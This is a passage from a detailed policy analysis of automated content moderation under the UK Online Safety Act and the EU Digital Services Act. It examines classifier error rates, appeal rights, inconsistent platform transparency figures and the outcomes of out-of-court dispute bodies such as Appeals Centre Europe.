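| Required error rate | None | None |

The most important difference is that a match is enough for removal, while a classifier's flag only starts an assessment. The standard for human involvement is worded the same way in both cases, although a classifier will normally produce many more doubtful flags. Smith points out that the reviewer of a flagged item does not have to be human. If people check only a proportion, a second automated system could presumably decide the rest.

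The draft gave services three things to consider when choosing that proportion. First, the effort they put into review should be "proportionate to the degree of accuracy" of the technology. This presumably means more review for a less accurate tool, although the wording could suggest the reverse. Second, they should prioritise items that are more likely to be false positives. Third, for abuse images and grooming, they should consider the importance of not sending false reports to the National Crime Agency (NCA), the UK body that receives reports of both.

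Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 public images in a month and 6,000 of them are abuse material. Staff review the 2,000 flags with the lowest scores and find that 1,600 are harmless. This is efficient, since they find 40% of the mistakes by checking 20% of the flags. But the 8,000 unchecked images still include 2,400 harmless ones. Under the EU's rule, staff would have had to look at all 8,000 before the company could report any of them. Under the UK draft, avoiding false reports was a factor to weigh, so a service could conclude that checking some of them was enough.

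Giving priority to doubtful items also distorts the error figures. Only 400 of the 2,000 reviewed images were abuse material, so precision among them is 20%, compared with 60% across all the flags. To measure its classifier's accuracy, the service must also review a random sample.

The draft called for services to set a threshold that struck "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". They had to consider how common the illegal material was, what share of detections were false positives, how well later checks would find them, and the risk of false reports to the NCA. Outputs also had to be explainable enough for a person to make a meaningful judgement. These requirements are sensible, but a service could consider them all and still settle on almost any error rate.

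### Complaints about detection technology

Ofcom says the Act requires a complaints procedure that is transparent and easy to use. Users can appeal if a service removes their post as illegal, or warns, suspends or bans them over it. A separate provision covers automated detection, which the Act calls proactive technology. Users can complain if this technology led a service to remove, restrict or demote their post and they believe the service used the technology in a way its terms do not allow. The terms must explain what kind of proactive technology the service uses, when the service uses it and how it works.

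This second kind of complaint covers a service using a classifier in a way its terms don't describe, so it doesn't cover the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Suppose a service's terms announce that a classifier looks for child abuse images, and the classifier flags a photograph of a child on a beach. The service has used the technology as it promised, so the user would need the ordinary appeal, which is about whether the picture is illegal. The second kind of complaint would help if the service had, for instance, used the same classifier to hide pictures of breastfeeding.

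Under Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), larger or riskier services deciding which appeals to hear first should consider how severe the penalty was, whether detection technology made the decision and how likely that technology is to produce false positives. If an appeal succeeds, the service should restore the post or account as far as it can. Where necessary, it should also try to prevent its automated systems from removing the same content again. This step should prevent cases like that of the Colombian cartoon, which Meta's software kept removing after 210 successful appeals.

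The code recommends less for complaints that the use of the technology breached the terms of service. The service should tell the user what it may do in response and mention the right to sue for breach of contract. Few people will sue over a deleted photograph. Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints, whereas a user under the EU regulation could take a case to a data protection authority.

Appeals will matter more if the new measures take effect, because every platform that hosts users' content would have to permanently ban adults it finds sharing CSAM. Martin describes exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images they were sent, since someone might send abuse material to harass the recipient. These exceptions cover people who did receive or share illegal material, so if a classifier and a reviewer both misjudged a parent's harmless picture, the parent would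 have to win an appeal. Neither the Act nor the existing code guarantees that a human will decide that appeal.

### Vague standards and over-removal

Smith's main objection to the 2025 draft was that users could not predict what would happen to their posts. Under human rights law, a restriction on speech must be clear enough for people to foresee its effects. A court considers whether the restriction is proportionate only after it passes this test. General principles can pass, but in the words of the judge Lord Sumption they must be "capable of being predictably applied". Smith argued that Ofcom's principles failed the test because each service would decide for itself how many false positives to accept and how many detections people should check.

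Two services could both record that they had weighed every factor in the draft and still differ widely in how many harmless images they flag. For example, imagined services might each host 1,000 public abuse images. The first sets a high threshold and has 95% precision and 60% recall, so it finds 600 of the images and wrongly flags about 30 others. The second sets a low threshold and has 60% precision and 95% recall, so it finds 950 and wrongly flags about 630 others, roughly twenty times as many as the first.

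Ofcom accepted that flexibility could cause "significant variation" between services in the effect on free expression. It argued that services differ in their risks and in the technology available to them, and that its criteria would keep the tools sufficiently accurate, effective and free of bias. It considered the interference proportionate given how serious the harms are. It added that a service might conclude that a tool fails the criteria if false positives are "consistently high" and the service cannot reduce them. Smith replied by asking how high they would have to be.

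A single national minimum for precision would be clearer, but precision falls as abuse material becomes rarer, so a service with very little of it would need a much stricter threshold than a service with a lot, and would miss a larger share of its abuse material. A more practical answer might be for each service to publish its own target. The existing code already tells some services to set and record targets for "the accuracy of decision making". Smith cites this as one more choice left to the provider, but Agarwal and colleagues' test of appeal reversals requires a recorded target. Ofcom can demand such records, and according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a log of developments by the law firm Reed Smith, it has fined companies that did not answer its information requests. Users would benefit more if the targets were public.

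Smith also objected that software has access only to the post and perhaps some other data from the platform, not to the outside facts that often separate a crime from an innocent act. Ofcom's draft proposed to handle this by combining accuracy criteria with human review. Ofcom later decided to recommend classifiers only for abuse images, which goes further towards meeting the objection because context matters much more for fraud or grooming. Context can still matter for images, however, as the fathers' medical photographs show.

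A detection gives the service "reason to suspect" that an item is illegal, but the Act requires "reasonable grounds to infer" this before the service treats the item as illegal. The second review determines whether those grounds exist. Smith found a passage in Ofcom's draft guidance that seemed to treat extra checks on detections as optional in some cases. A service that skipped them would be removing posts on weaker grounds than the Act requires.

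Ofcom has made some concessions on privacy and encryption. Its rules will not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high costs or the need to redesign a product will not alone justify an exemption. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes complaints from the Act's supporters that enforcement is weak and slow, alongside complaints about over-removal and privacy. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult, gather evidence and take account of human rights law, but that it is looking for ways to work faster.

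So far, companies have mostly been under pressure to detect more. Reed Smith's log records that in October 2026 Ofcom opened the first two investigations under its programme on intimate images, both into adult sites that may have failed to use hash matching or an alternative. The file-sharing service Transfer.it had already adopted perceptual matching after Ofcom raised concerns about abuse images. The log's entries on hash matching for September and October include no case against a service for removing too much. This gives companies a reason to choose thresholds that miss fewer images.

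## The EU's Digital Services Act: notice, human review and published error rates

The EU's general rules on notice and appeals remained in force after the EU's exception for scanning messages ended, because they belong to a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The Act's final text covers decisions that a service makes under its own rules as well as decisions about illegal content (Council of the European Union, 2022). Platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

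To see how the Act works, suppose that in 2026 a user in Lisbon posts the pink image from the Brazilian breast cancer case on Instagram, with its Portuguese title and photographs, and a nudity classifier removes it before anyone at Meta sees it.

### What the notice must tell the user

Article 17 requires Instagram to send this user a statement of reasons by the day the removal takes effect. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule Instagram applied, why the post breaks that rule and how the user can contest the decision. It must also disclose any automation used to find the post or to decide to remove it. The same duty applies when a service suspends an account, stops paying a user or shows a post to fewer people.

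The Brazilian user learned neither that a classifier had acted nor that Meta's rules made an exception for breast cancer awareness. Article 17 requires platforms to tell users when a classifier has acted. It also requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" that allow the user to appeal effectively. A notice that quoted the nudity rule without its health exception would probably fall short, although the Act does not mention exceptions.

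Companies and campaigners disagree about how much detail this requires. In April 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, filed a complaint about Facebook's statements of reasons, arguing that a statement must identify the specific content and the disputed aspect of it. Under that reading, the Lisbon user would learn that Instagram objected to the uncovered nipples in five photographs, and could reply that the rules allow them in posts about breast cancer. Article 17 does not mention the classifier's score, threshold or error rate.

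| Duty | Applies to | Timing | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services of any size | By the start of the restriction | The service has no contact details; bulk deceptive advertising; orders from an authority |
| Complaint system (Article 20) | Online platforms | Open for at least six months after the user learns of the decision | Micro and small companies |
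| Copy of each statement to an EU database (Article 24) | Online platforms | "Without undue delay" | Micro and small companies |
| Report with accuracy indicators (Article 15) | Online intermediaries | Every year | Micro and small companies |
| Accuracy indicators for each official EU language (Article 42) | Very large platforms | Every six months | Languages in which the platform used no automation |

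A small company has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. It loses these exemptions if its platform becomes "very large", which requires 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Who decides the complaint

The Lisbon user can complain free of charge, and Instagram must restore the post without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms from leaving those decisions to software alone. Meta could therefore still let software remove a post like the footage of Al-Shifa Hospital, but could not let software alone reject the appeal.

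The wording still leaves platforms some freedom. A moderator could approve software's recommendation within seconds, and that might count as supervision. The Act does not require a different reviewer from the one who made the original decision, and it sets no deadline beyond "timely". If people frequently submit plainly unfounded complaints, platforms must warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a time.

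Even with fewer moderators, TikTok could probably have a person look at every complaint. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, writes that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, about 41% fewer than in October 2024. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. If users appealed 3% of the removals, roughly the share of YouTube video removals appealed in 2020, each moderator would receive about seven complaints per working day. To review every removal in advance, each moderator would have to make more than 200 decisions per working day.

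Users also have to be able to find and use the complaint system. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions did not comply with the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. In December 2026 Meta avoided a possible fine by promising to make it easier to report content on Facebook and Instagram. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) considers the improvement superficial and notes that unjustified account bans remain a problem.

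Article 20 covers only online platforms, which are services that spread users' content to the public. Private cloud storage is a hosting service but not a platform. A father in the EU whose phone backed up medical photographs, as Mark's did, could therefore demand a statement of reasons from the storage service, but he could not use Article 20 to have a person review his complaint.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, in any kind of service. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, the person can demand that a human intervene. Losing an account that provides someone's income is more likely to count as a significant effect than losing one post.

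The sums can be small. In a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian court had found that a credit agency broke the GDPR by failing to explain an automated assessment that had kept someone from getting a phone contract worth €10 a month. But Article 22 would not have helped Mark or Cassio, because Google's reviewers had confirmed the classifier's flags, so the decisions were not solely automated.

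### Three measures and no formula

Meta should also count the Lisbon user's case in its public figures. Article 15 requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Since July 2025 they have had to collect the data for a common template, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The template has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall, so companies must now report the two measures that Wei and colleagues recommended, and they must also describe their method.

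The template's instructions state only that the field "must indicate the accuracy of the content moderation measures taken by automated means". They do not define accuracy or specify which posts a company should check, how many, or who should judge them.

The instructions also ask for all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally. Among removed posts, accuracy and precision are the same number, because both are the share of removals that were correct. Recall cannot be calculated, because the posts the software missed are not in the group. A company therefore has to include other posts, and its choice of posts can affect the result more than the quality of its classifier does.

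A platform must also choose how to identify mistakes. Suppose it automatically removes 10 million posts, users appeal 300,000 of the removals and the platform reverses 90,000. It could report that 99.1% of its removals stood. If people instead checked 1,000 random removals and found 50 mistakes, the platform would report a precision of 95%. The Commission's instructions would apparently allow either number, if the platform explained how it was calculated.

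The first number also depends on how easy it is to appeal. If the platform hid its appeal button and reversals fell to 30,000, that number would rise to 99.7%, while the audit result would stay at about 95%.

### What the platforms reported

The first reports to use the template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects them from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The table shows the overall figures five of these platforms reported for their automated moderation.

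| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software apparently missed nearly half of all violations and was still 100% accurate. This is possible if Facebook counted the harmless posts that its software correctly left alone. With a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, the software made about one mistake for every two posts that broke a rule. If no more than about 1% of all posts broke a rule, its accuracy was at least 99.5%, which rounds to 100%.

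TikTok must have calculated accuracy differently. If it measured all three figures on the same items, then for every 1,000 that broke a rule, its software removed 938, missed 62 and wrongly removed about 23 harmless ones. Those 85 mistakes are 8.2% of the total only if the total is about 1,040 items. That total would include almost no harmless items that the software left up, although such items make up most of what people post. Facebook's 100% and TikTok's 91.8% therefore do not show which company has the better classifier.

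TikTok's recall also looks odd because it equals the share of removals that, according to Social Media Today, TikTok's software made without human review in the same six months. This may be a coincidence. But if TikTok used that share as its recall, the figure measures how many removals were automated and leaves out rule-breaking posts that neither software nor staff found.

Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of items. With 94% precision and 95% recall, its software would remove 950 of every 1,000 rule-breaking items, miss 50 and wrongly remove about 61 harmless ones. That is about 111 mistakes among at least 1,061 items, so accuracy would be about 90% or higher, but Snapchat reported 84%. The company may have averaged results from several systems or used different samples for different measures.

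YouTube's recall of 0.15% is the hardest to interpret. Software first flags nearly all the videos that YouTube removes, so the figure cannot mean that the software finds almost nothing. Google may have counted only removals without any human involvement, or compared them with an estimate of all the rule-breaking videos and comments that stayed up. The precision of 86.4% is easier to understand and implies that about one automated removal in seven was wrong.

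Precision is the most comparable of the three measures because it does not depend on how many harmless posts a company includes. But TikTok's 97.6% and YouTube's 86.4% may differ because of how the companies identified mistakes. If TikTok counted a removal as correct unless a user successfully appealed, its figure is an upper limit on precision. The figure is an estimate if reviewers instead checked a random sample, and TikTok's software may then actually be more precise than YouTube's.

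### Reversal shares for TikTok

TikTok's worldwide figures provide a rough check. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175,302,085 videos from October to December 2025 and reinstated 8,360,780 (4.8%). Adding the previous quarter, to cover the same six months as the EU report, gives 379.8 million removals and 17.3 million reinstatements (4.6%).

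That is almost twice the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's precision in the EU. The two figures now cover the same period, but the worldwide counts include only videos, while the EU total also includes comments. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok counted comments for the first time in the second half of 2025. Both percentages could be correct if the software judges comments better than videos, or if users rarely appeal the removal of a comment.

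Adding comments also makes it difficult to compare TikTok's figures over time. The company reported removing around 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) and about 112 million in the second half. Reversals as a share of removals could therefore fall steeply between the two periods even if TikTok judged videos no more accurately than before.

The share of TikTok's EU moderation decisions reversed after appeals in the second half of 2025 could be calculated from at least three totals. TikTok announced 112 million removals. Its formal report lists 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, a category that can include milder measures such as demotion. The EU database contains 169.2 million actions in the same category. If TikTok had reversed 2.5 million decisions after appeals, the share would be 2.2%, 1.0% or 1.5%, respectively. At most one of these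 totals can match the number of decisions that users could appeal.

### 165 million appeals

In February 2026 the European Commission announced that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Act took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. These figures are evidence that many people use the right to complain and that complaints often succeed. Because users choose which decisions to appeal, the 30% figure does not measure how often platforms' decisions are wrong overall.

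The total also mixes different kinds of decision. Article 20 lets people complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported, as well as when it removes something of their own. Classifiers made some of the original decisions, and people made others. Overturn rates also vary widely between services. Google Shopping's was 71%. Apple reversed only 8 of 370 decisions in account appeals, or 2%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. A shift in appeals from one service to another could change the EU's overall rate without any platform becoming more or less accurate.

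The Commission's announcement does not give the total number of decisions that users could have appealed, so the share reversed cannot be calculated from it. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent 630 million statements of reasons to the EU database in the second half of 2025. At that pace they would send about 2.5 billion in two years, and 50 million reversals would be 2% of that. This figure is only a rough guide, because other services also made decisions, which would lower the share, and the eight platforms may have made fewer decisions in earlier periods, which would raise it.

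The 50 million reversals are roughly a minimum count of the platforms' mistakes, whatever total they are divided by, except that reversals prompted by new information or new rules don't count as mistakes.

### What the database records

Platforms must send the Commission a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, for a public database. Each entry records the type of content, the rule the platform applied, and whether it used automation to detect the content and to decide what to do about it. In principle, anyone can therefore count, for example, how many videos Instagram automatically removed for nudity.

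In practice, many platforms fill in the content type in a way that defeats the purpose. Trujillo and colleagues found that:

- Facebook and Instagram labelled more than 75% of their entries "other", all of them concerning accounts.
- Pinterest labelled every entry "other" and nearly always described the item as a "Pin", which can be an image or a video.
- X classified almost all of its 218,000 entries as synthetic media, a category meant for artificially generated content, and only a few dozen as text.
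- TikTok used the widest range of content types, with 8% of its entries under "other", but never used the category for synthetic media.

The automation fields are no more reliable. X recorded nearly all its decisions as involving no automation, although it supposedly made them on the day each post appeared. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their 237 million entries as fully automated, even though their own reports described extensive automated moderation. The database is supposed to contain the same statements that users receive. If Meta's entries match its notices, no Facebook or Instagram user was told in those six months that software alone had removed a post.

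The totals that platforms reported also differ from those in the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contains only 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and submitted 690,000. Facebook's two totals differ by only about 7%, so a very large platform can report consistently. Half of X's entries took at least a month to arrive, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days.

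Studies had found some of these problems before the new template existed. The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that matching categories would now make it possible to check the reports against the database. Trujillo and colleagues did so and concluded that companies still interpreted the questions differently despite the common format. They want clearer definitions, more mandatory fields and automatic checks before a company can publish its report. The Commission discussed the database and the reports with very large platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

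Better data entry would still not show which classifiers cause the most successful appeals. The database records the type of content and whether automation was used, but not the outcome of a later complaint. In the template for company reports, companies give the number of complaints users made and the number of decisions they reversed, but not whether software made the decision or whether the item was a text, an image or a video. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) has separate files for appeals and automation, and nothing connects an appeal in one to an automated decision in the other.

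No public dataset therefore appears to link content type, automation and appeal outcome. Platforms must already have most of this information, since they write the statement of reasons and later decide the complaint. If they added the outcome to the original database entry, outsiders could calculate what share of automated video removals under one rule were reversed and compare it with the share for images. Companies must report accuracy for each moderation system, but the template makes reporting it by content type optional.

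### Accuracy in different languages

The Act requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language, because a classifier trained mostly on English may do worse in Maltese. At most four of the eight platforms gave this breakdown for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content.

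Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Belgium has three official languages, so a classifier that worked well in French and badly in Dutch could look average there. Germany's figure would include posts in Turkish and Arabic as well as German.

The language figures can also omit mistakes that involve language. Under the Commission's instructions, a post does not count towards any language if the alleged violation lies solely in its images. The Lisbon user's post would therefore not count, because the classifier flagged its photographs. Yet the Oversight Board blamed the Brazilian removal on the software's failure to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. The same failure in Lisbon would not lower Instagram's published accuracy figure for Portuguese.

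The published error rates omit languages without official status in the EU, even if millions of residents speak them. Arabic is the most worrying example. According to press reports in 2021, internal Facebook documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen included an estimate that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly removed nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. If this means that 77% of the removals were wrong, the software's precision in Arabic was 23%.

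The estimate is old and concerns one kind of rule, so it does not describe Meta's current systems. But a problem of that size could easily go unnoticed in an overall figure like Facebook's 96%. If 2% of removals were in a language with 23% precision and the rest had 97.5% precision, the overall figure would still be 96%.

The language requirement also depends on how the Commission classifies a service. In August 2026, it added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). All three must publish reports every six months, with the first due within six months of designation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Reddit and Roblox will have to report accuracy by language, but ChatGPT will not, because that part of Article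 42 applies only to platforms.

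## Appeals Centre Europe: review from outside the platform

If Instagram rejects the Lisbon user's complaint, Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets the user take the dispute to an independent body. People who reported a post that Instagram left up have the same right. Most of the accuracy figures described so far come from companies judging their own decisions. The Article 21 bodies are outsiders, but they depend on the platform for evidence, and the platform can ignore their conclusions.

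### Who runs the bodies and who pays

In each EU country, a Digital Services Coordinator supervises compliance with the Act. It can certify a dispute settlement body for up to five years, and the body can then take cases from anywhere in the EU. Under Article 21, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a body must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and not link its members' pay to the outcome of cases.

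Users choose which dispute settlement body to use. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, considers posts in most languages spoken in the EU, but its forms are not available in Portuguese. The Lisbon user could instead try ADR Center in Italy, which is certified to handle disputes in Portuguese about sexualised content, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Users do not have to complain to the platform first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, and they can still go to court at any stage.

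Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified dispute bodies, all free to users. The platform pays whether it wins or loses. The Commission's original proposal followed a laboratory experiment in which complainants paid a significant fee and got it back only if they won. The final law allows a nominal fee, but a body that charges one loses cases to bodies that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it.

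Sullivan and colleagues argue that letting users file disputes for free encourages quantity over quality. They write from experience with a working group of platforms, and those platforms would save money if there were fewer cases. About half the disputes Appeals Centre Europe receives are ineligible, which supports their concern, but users win more than half of the cases it examines in full. A fee would also deter people with good cases about posts worth little money.

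Lawmakers made the decisions non-binding because critics feared that binding ones would hand the courts' work to private bodies. Platforms must engage "in good faith", but they don't have to restore or remove anything.

### How the Centre decides a case

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2024), certified the Centre until September 2029. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in the year to March 2026. The Centre does not take disputes about child sexual abuse material, copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts, so it could not have helped a parent wrongly accused over a medical photograph.

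According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), staff first check that a dispute is eligible, meaning that it is within the Centre's scope and contains enough information. They then ask the platform for the post, or for the last post that led to a suspension. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, staff may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour. When a user complains about a post that is still online, staff can view it through the link the user provided.

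If the reviewers have the post, they decide whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions, taking human rights into account. The Lisbon user would therefore have a strong case under Instagram's exception for breast cancer awareness. Decisions took 65 days on average, so an October awareness campaign would be over by then.

### Default decisions and reviewed cases

From April 2025 to March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It decided 10,285 of these by the end of March. After examining the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and agreed with the platform in 1,193. The other 7,378, or 72%, were default decisions.

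Users therefore won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which anyone at the Centre saw the content. Only the second figure helps measure the quality of moderation, because the Centre issues a default decision when the platform does not supply the evidence, and the post or account may still have broken the rules. In its first report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, the Centre said that more than three-quarters of its decisions overturned the platform, but according to RTÉ about two-thirds of those were default decisions.

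The share of defaults varies greatly by type of dispute. The figure for suspensions in this table is roughly the total minus the other defaults.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Reviewed with content | Default decisions | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | over 5,000 | under 150 | about 5,000 | 35% |
| A removed post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | about 1,200 | 52% |
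| A post left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | about 1,100 | 63% |

### Results by platform and rule

Among reviewed cases, the Centre overturned these shares of each platform's decisions:

| Platform | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave a post up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) |
| Instagram | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) |
| TikTok | 41 of 83 (49%) | 353 of 564 (63%) |
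| YouTube | Not published | 121 of 227 (53%) |

The three platforms' results for removals are close enough that the differences could be due to chance. The differences between rules are larger:

| Rule | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave a post up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 22 of 36 (61%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
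| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |

On restricted goods, the Centre thought that most of the disputed removals were wrong and that none of the disputed posts left online should have come down. Both results suggest platforms enforce this rule too strictly, though the second rests on only 19 cases. For hate speech, by contrast, the Centre often found that platforms had removed harmless posts, and it found many more cases where they had left hateful posts up. Changing a classifier's threshold would not be enough to fix both problems.

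The report does not break down the results by content type, or by whether software or a person made the original decision. It describes the removal of a Czech photographer's artistic nude with blurred nipples, which looks like a typical classifier error, but a hurried moderator could have made the same mistake. The statement of reasons that a platform sends the user should disclose any automation, so the Centre could record this when it accepts a case, along with whether the post was text, an image or a video. It would then have some of the data that the EU's public database lacks.

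In Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*, Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, attributes many errors to weak review of context, a lack of language expertise and users who deliberately evade detection, for example by replacing letters in slurs with symbols. His explanation fits the disputes submitted by digiQ, a Slovak digital safety group, which mostly concerned hate speech in Slovak. The Centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed for digiQ. It says the posts had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed, but does not say how many fell into each group.

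### Suspensions without evidence

The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and by March 2026 users had submitted more than 14,000. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the Centre could review fewer than 150 because platforms rarely supplied the relevant content. Meta supplied it for about 2% of eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts (fewer than 100 of more than 4,600).

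According to the Centre, platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied all the details the platforms agreed were necessary. Some send other information instead, such as the user's profile text. Others argue that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content, which the Centre disputes. Hughes told Courthouse News that platforms often cite "operational limitations".

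YouTube gave a different reason after the Centre's first report. A spokesperson quoted in *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* said the Centre had not set up the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first items. But Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) states that Google supplied only two of more than 850 items requested between October 2025 and September 2026, so privacy safeguards were evidently not the only obstacle.

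Some of the missing evidence may be account data rather than posts. Most of the eligible suspensions were for breaking rules about accounts, and a platform that bans someone for running a fake account may be relying on login records or links to other accounts. A single post would not settle such a case, but the platform could still send a summary of its evidence. If it cannot reconstruct why it banned someone, its own staff cannot properly review the ban either.

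The 35% overturn rate for suspensions is lower than the rate for posts, but it doesn't show that suspensions are more accurate. Platforms in effect chose which cases the Centre could examine, and they may find it easier to produce evidence when a violation is clear. The Centre found against the platform in about 45 of the suspension cases it examined. Among all the suspensions it decided, the share that were wrong could range from about 1%, if every suspension it could not examine was correct, to about 98%, if every one was a mistake.

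A platform faces few consequences for withholding evidence. It loses the case by default, but it can ignore the decision, and it would have paid the fee anyway. The user gets a favourable ruling that does not address whether they broke a rule, and usually remains banned.

### Mistakes that survive an internal appeal

The 1,714 decisions overturned after review had all stood until the Centre examined them. Some users may have gone straight to the Centre without first appealing to the platform, and the report does not give their number. The report is therefore strong evidence that platforms leave mistakes uncorrected, but it does not measure how often their own appeal reviewers miss them.

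User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider before the body rules. Platforms reversed themselves at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. These reversals suggest that some mistakes persist only because nobody has looked carefully, though a platform may also give in because defending a decision is not worth the effort.

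Neither body's overturn rate measures a platform's error rate. The selection formula applies here too, and cases can drop out at more stages. A user has to object, learn that outside bodies exist and submit an eligible dispute, and in most cases the platform has to supply the content. The Centre overturned 265 removals by Facebook and Instagram in a year, while the two services sent 237 million statements of reasons to the EU database in six months. The 265 overturned removals are a minimum count of errors, far too small to test any realistic accuracy target.

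A few organisations also account for much of the caseload. Three groups that campaign against hate speech or work on online safety submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed cases about posts left up. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of these cases, compared with about 57% of the rest. In March 2026 another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram comments on a single football match, and the Centre found against Meta in all 20 it had reviewed. If it found against Meta in 300 such cases, Instagram's overturn rate for posts left up would rise from 71% to 79%, even if Instagram's moderation did not change.

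The Centre's overall overturn rate has since risen sharply, to 74% of the decisions it reviewed between October 2025 and September 2026, a period that overlaps with the previous report by six months. It received 43,000 disputes and examined the content in nearly 5,000, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). More than 1,000 of those concerned suspected scams that platforms had left up, and the Centre found violations in 86% of them. Without the scam cases, the overall rate would still be about 71%, so they explain only a small part of the increase. Platforms may have become less accurate, or users and campaigners may have become better at choosing cases.

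### Other bodies and what platforms do with the decisions

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in only 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. It decided 66% of disputes on the basis of missing information when they involved restricted content and the platform was supposed to provide the material. That is close to the Centre's share of default decisions for removed posts, so the problem is not unique to the Centre. Austria's body, RTR, reported that a complicated process for connecting platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

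The Centre does not receive consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions. Meta restored the Czech photograph, and TikTok accepted a decision in favour of a suspended Romanian user. But of more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups, the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. Platforms rejected the others or did not reply.

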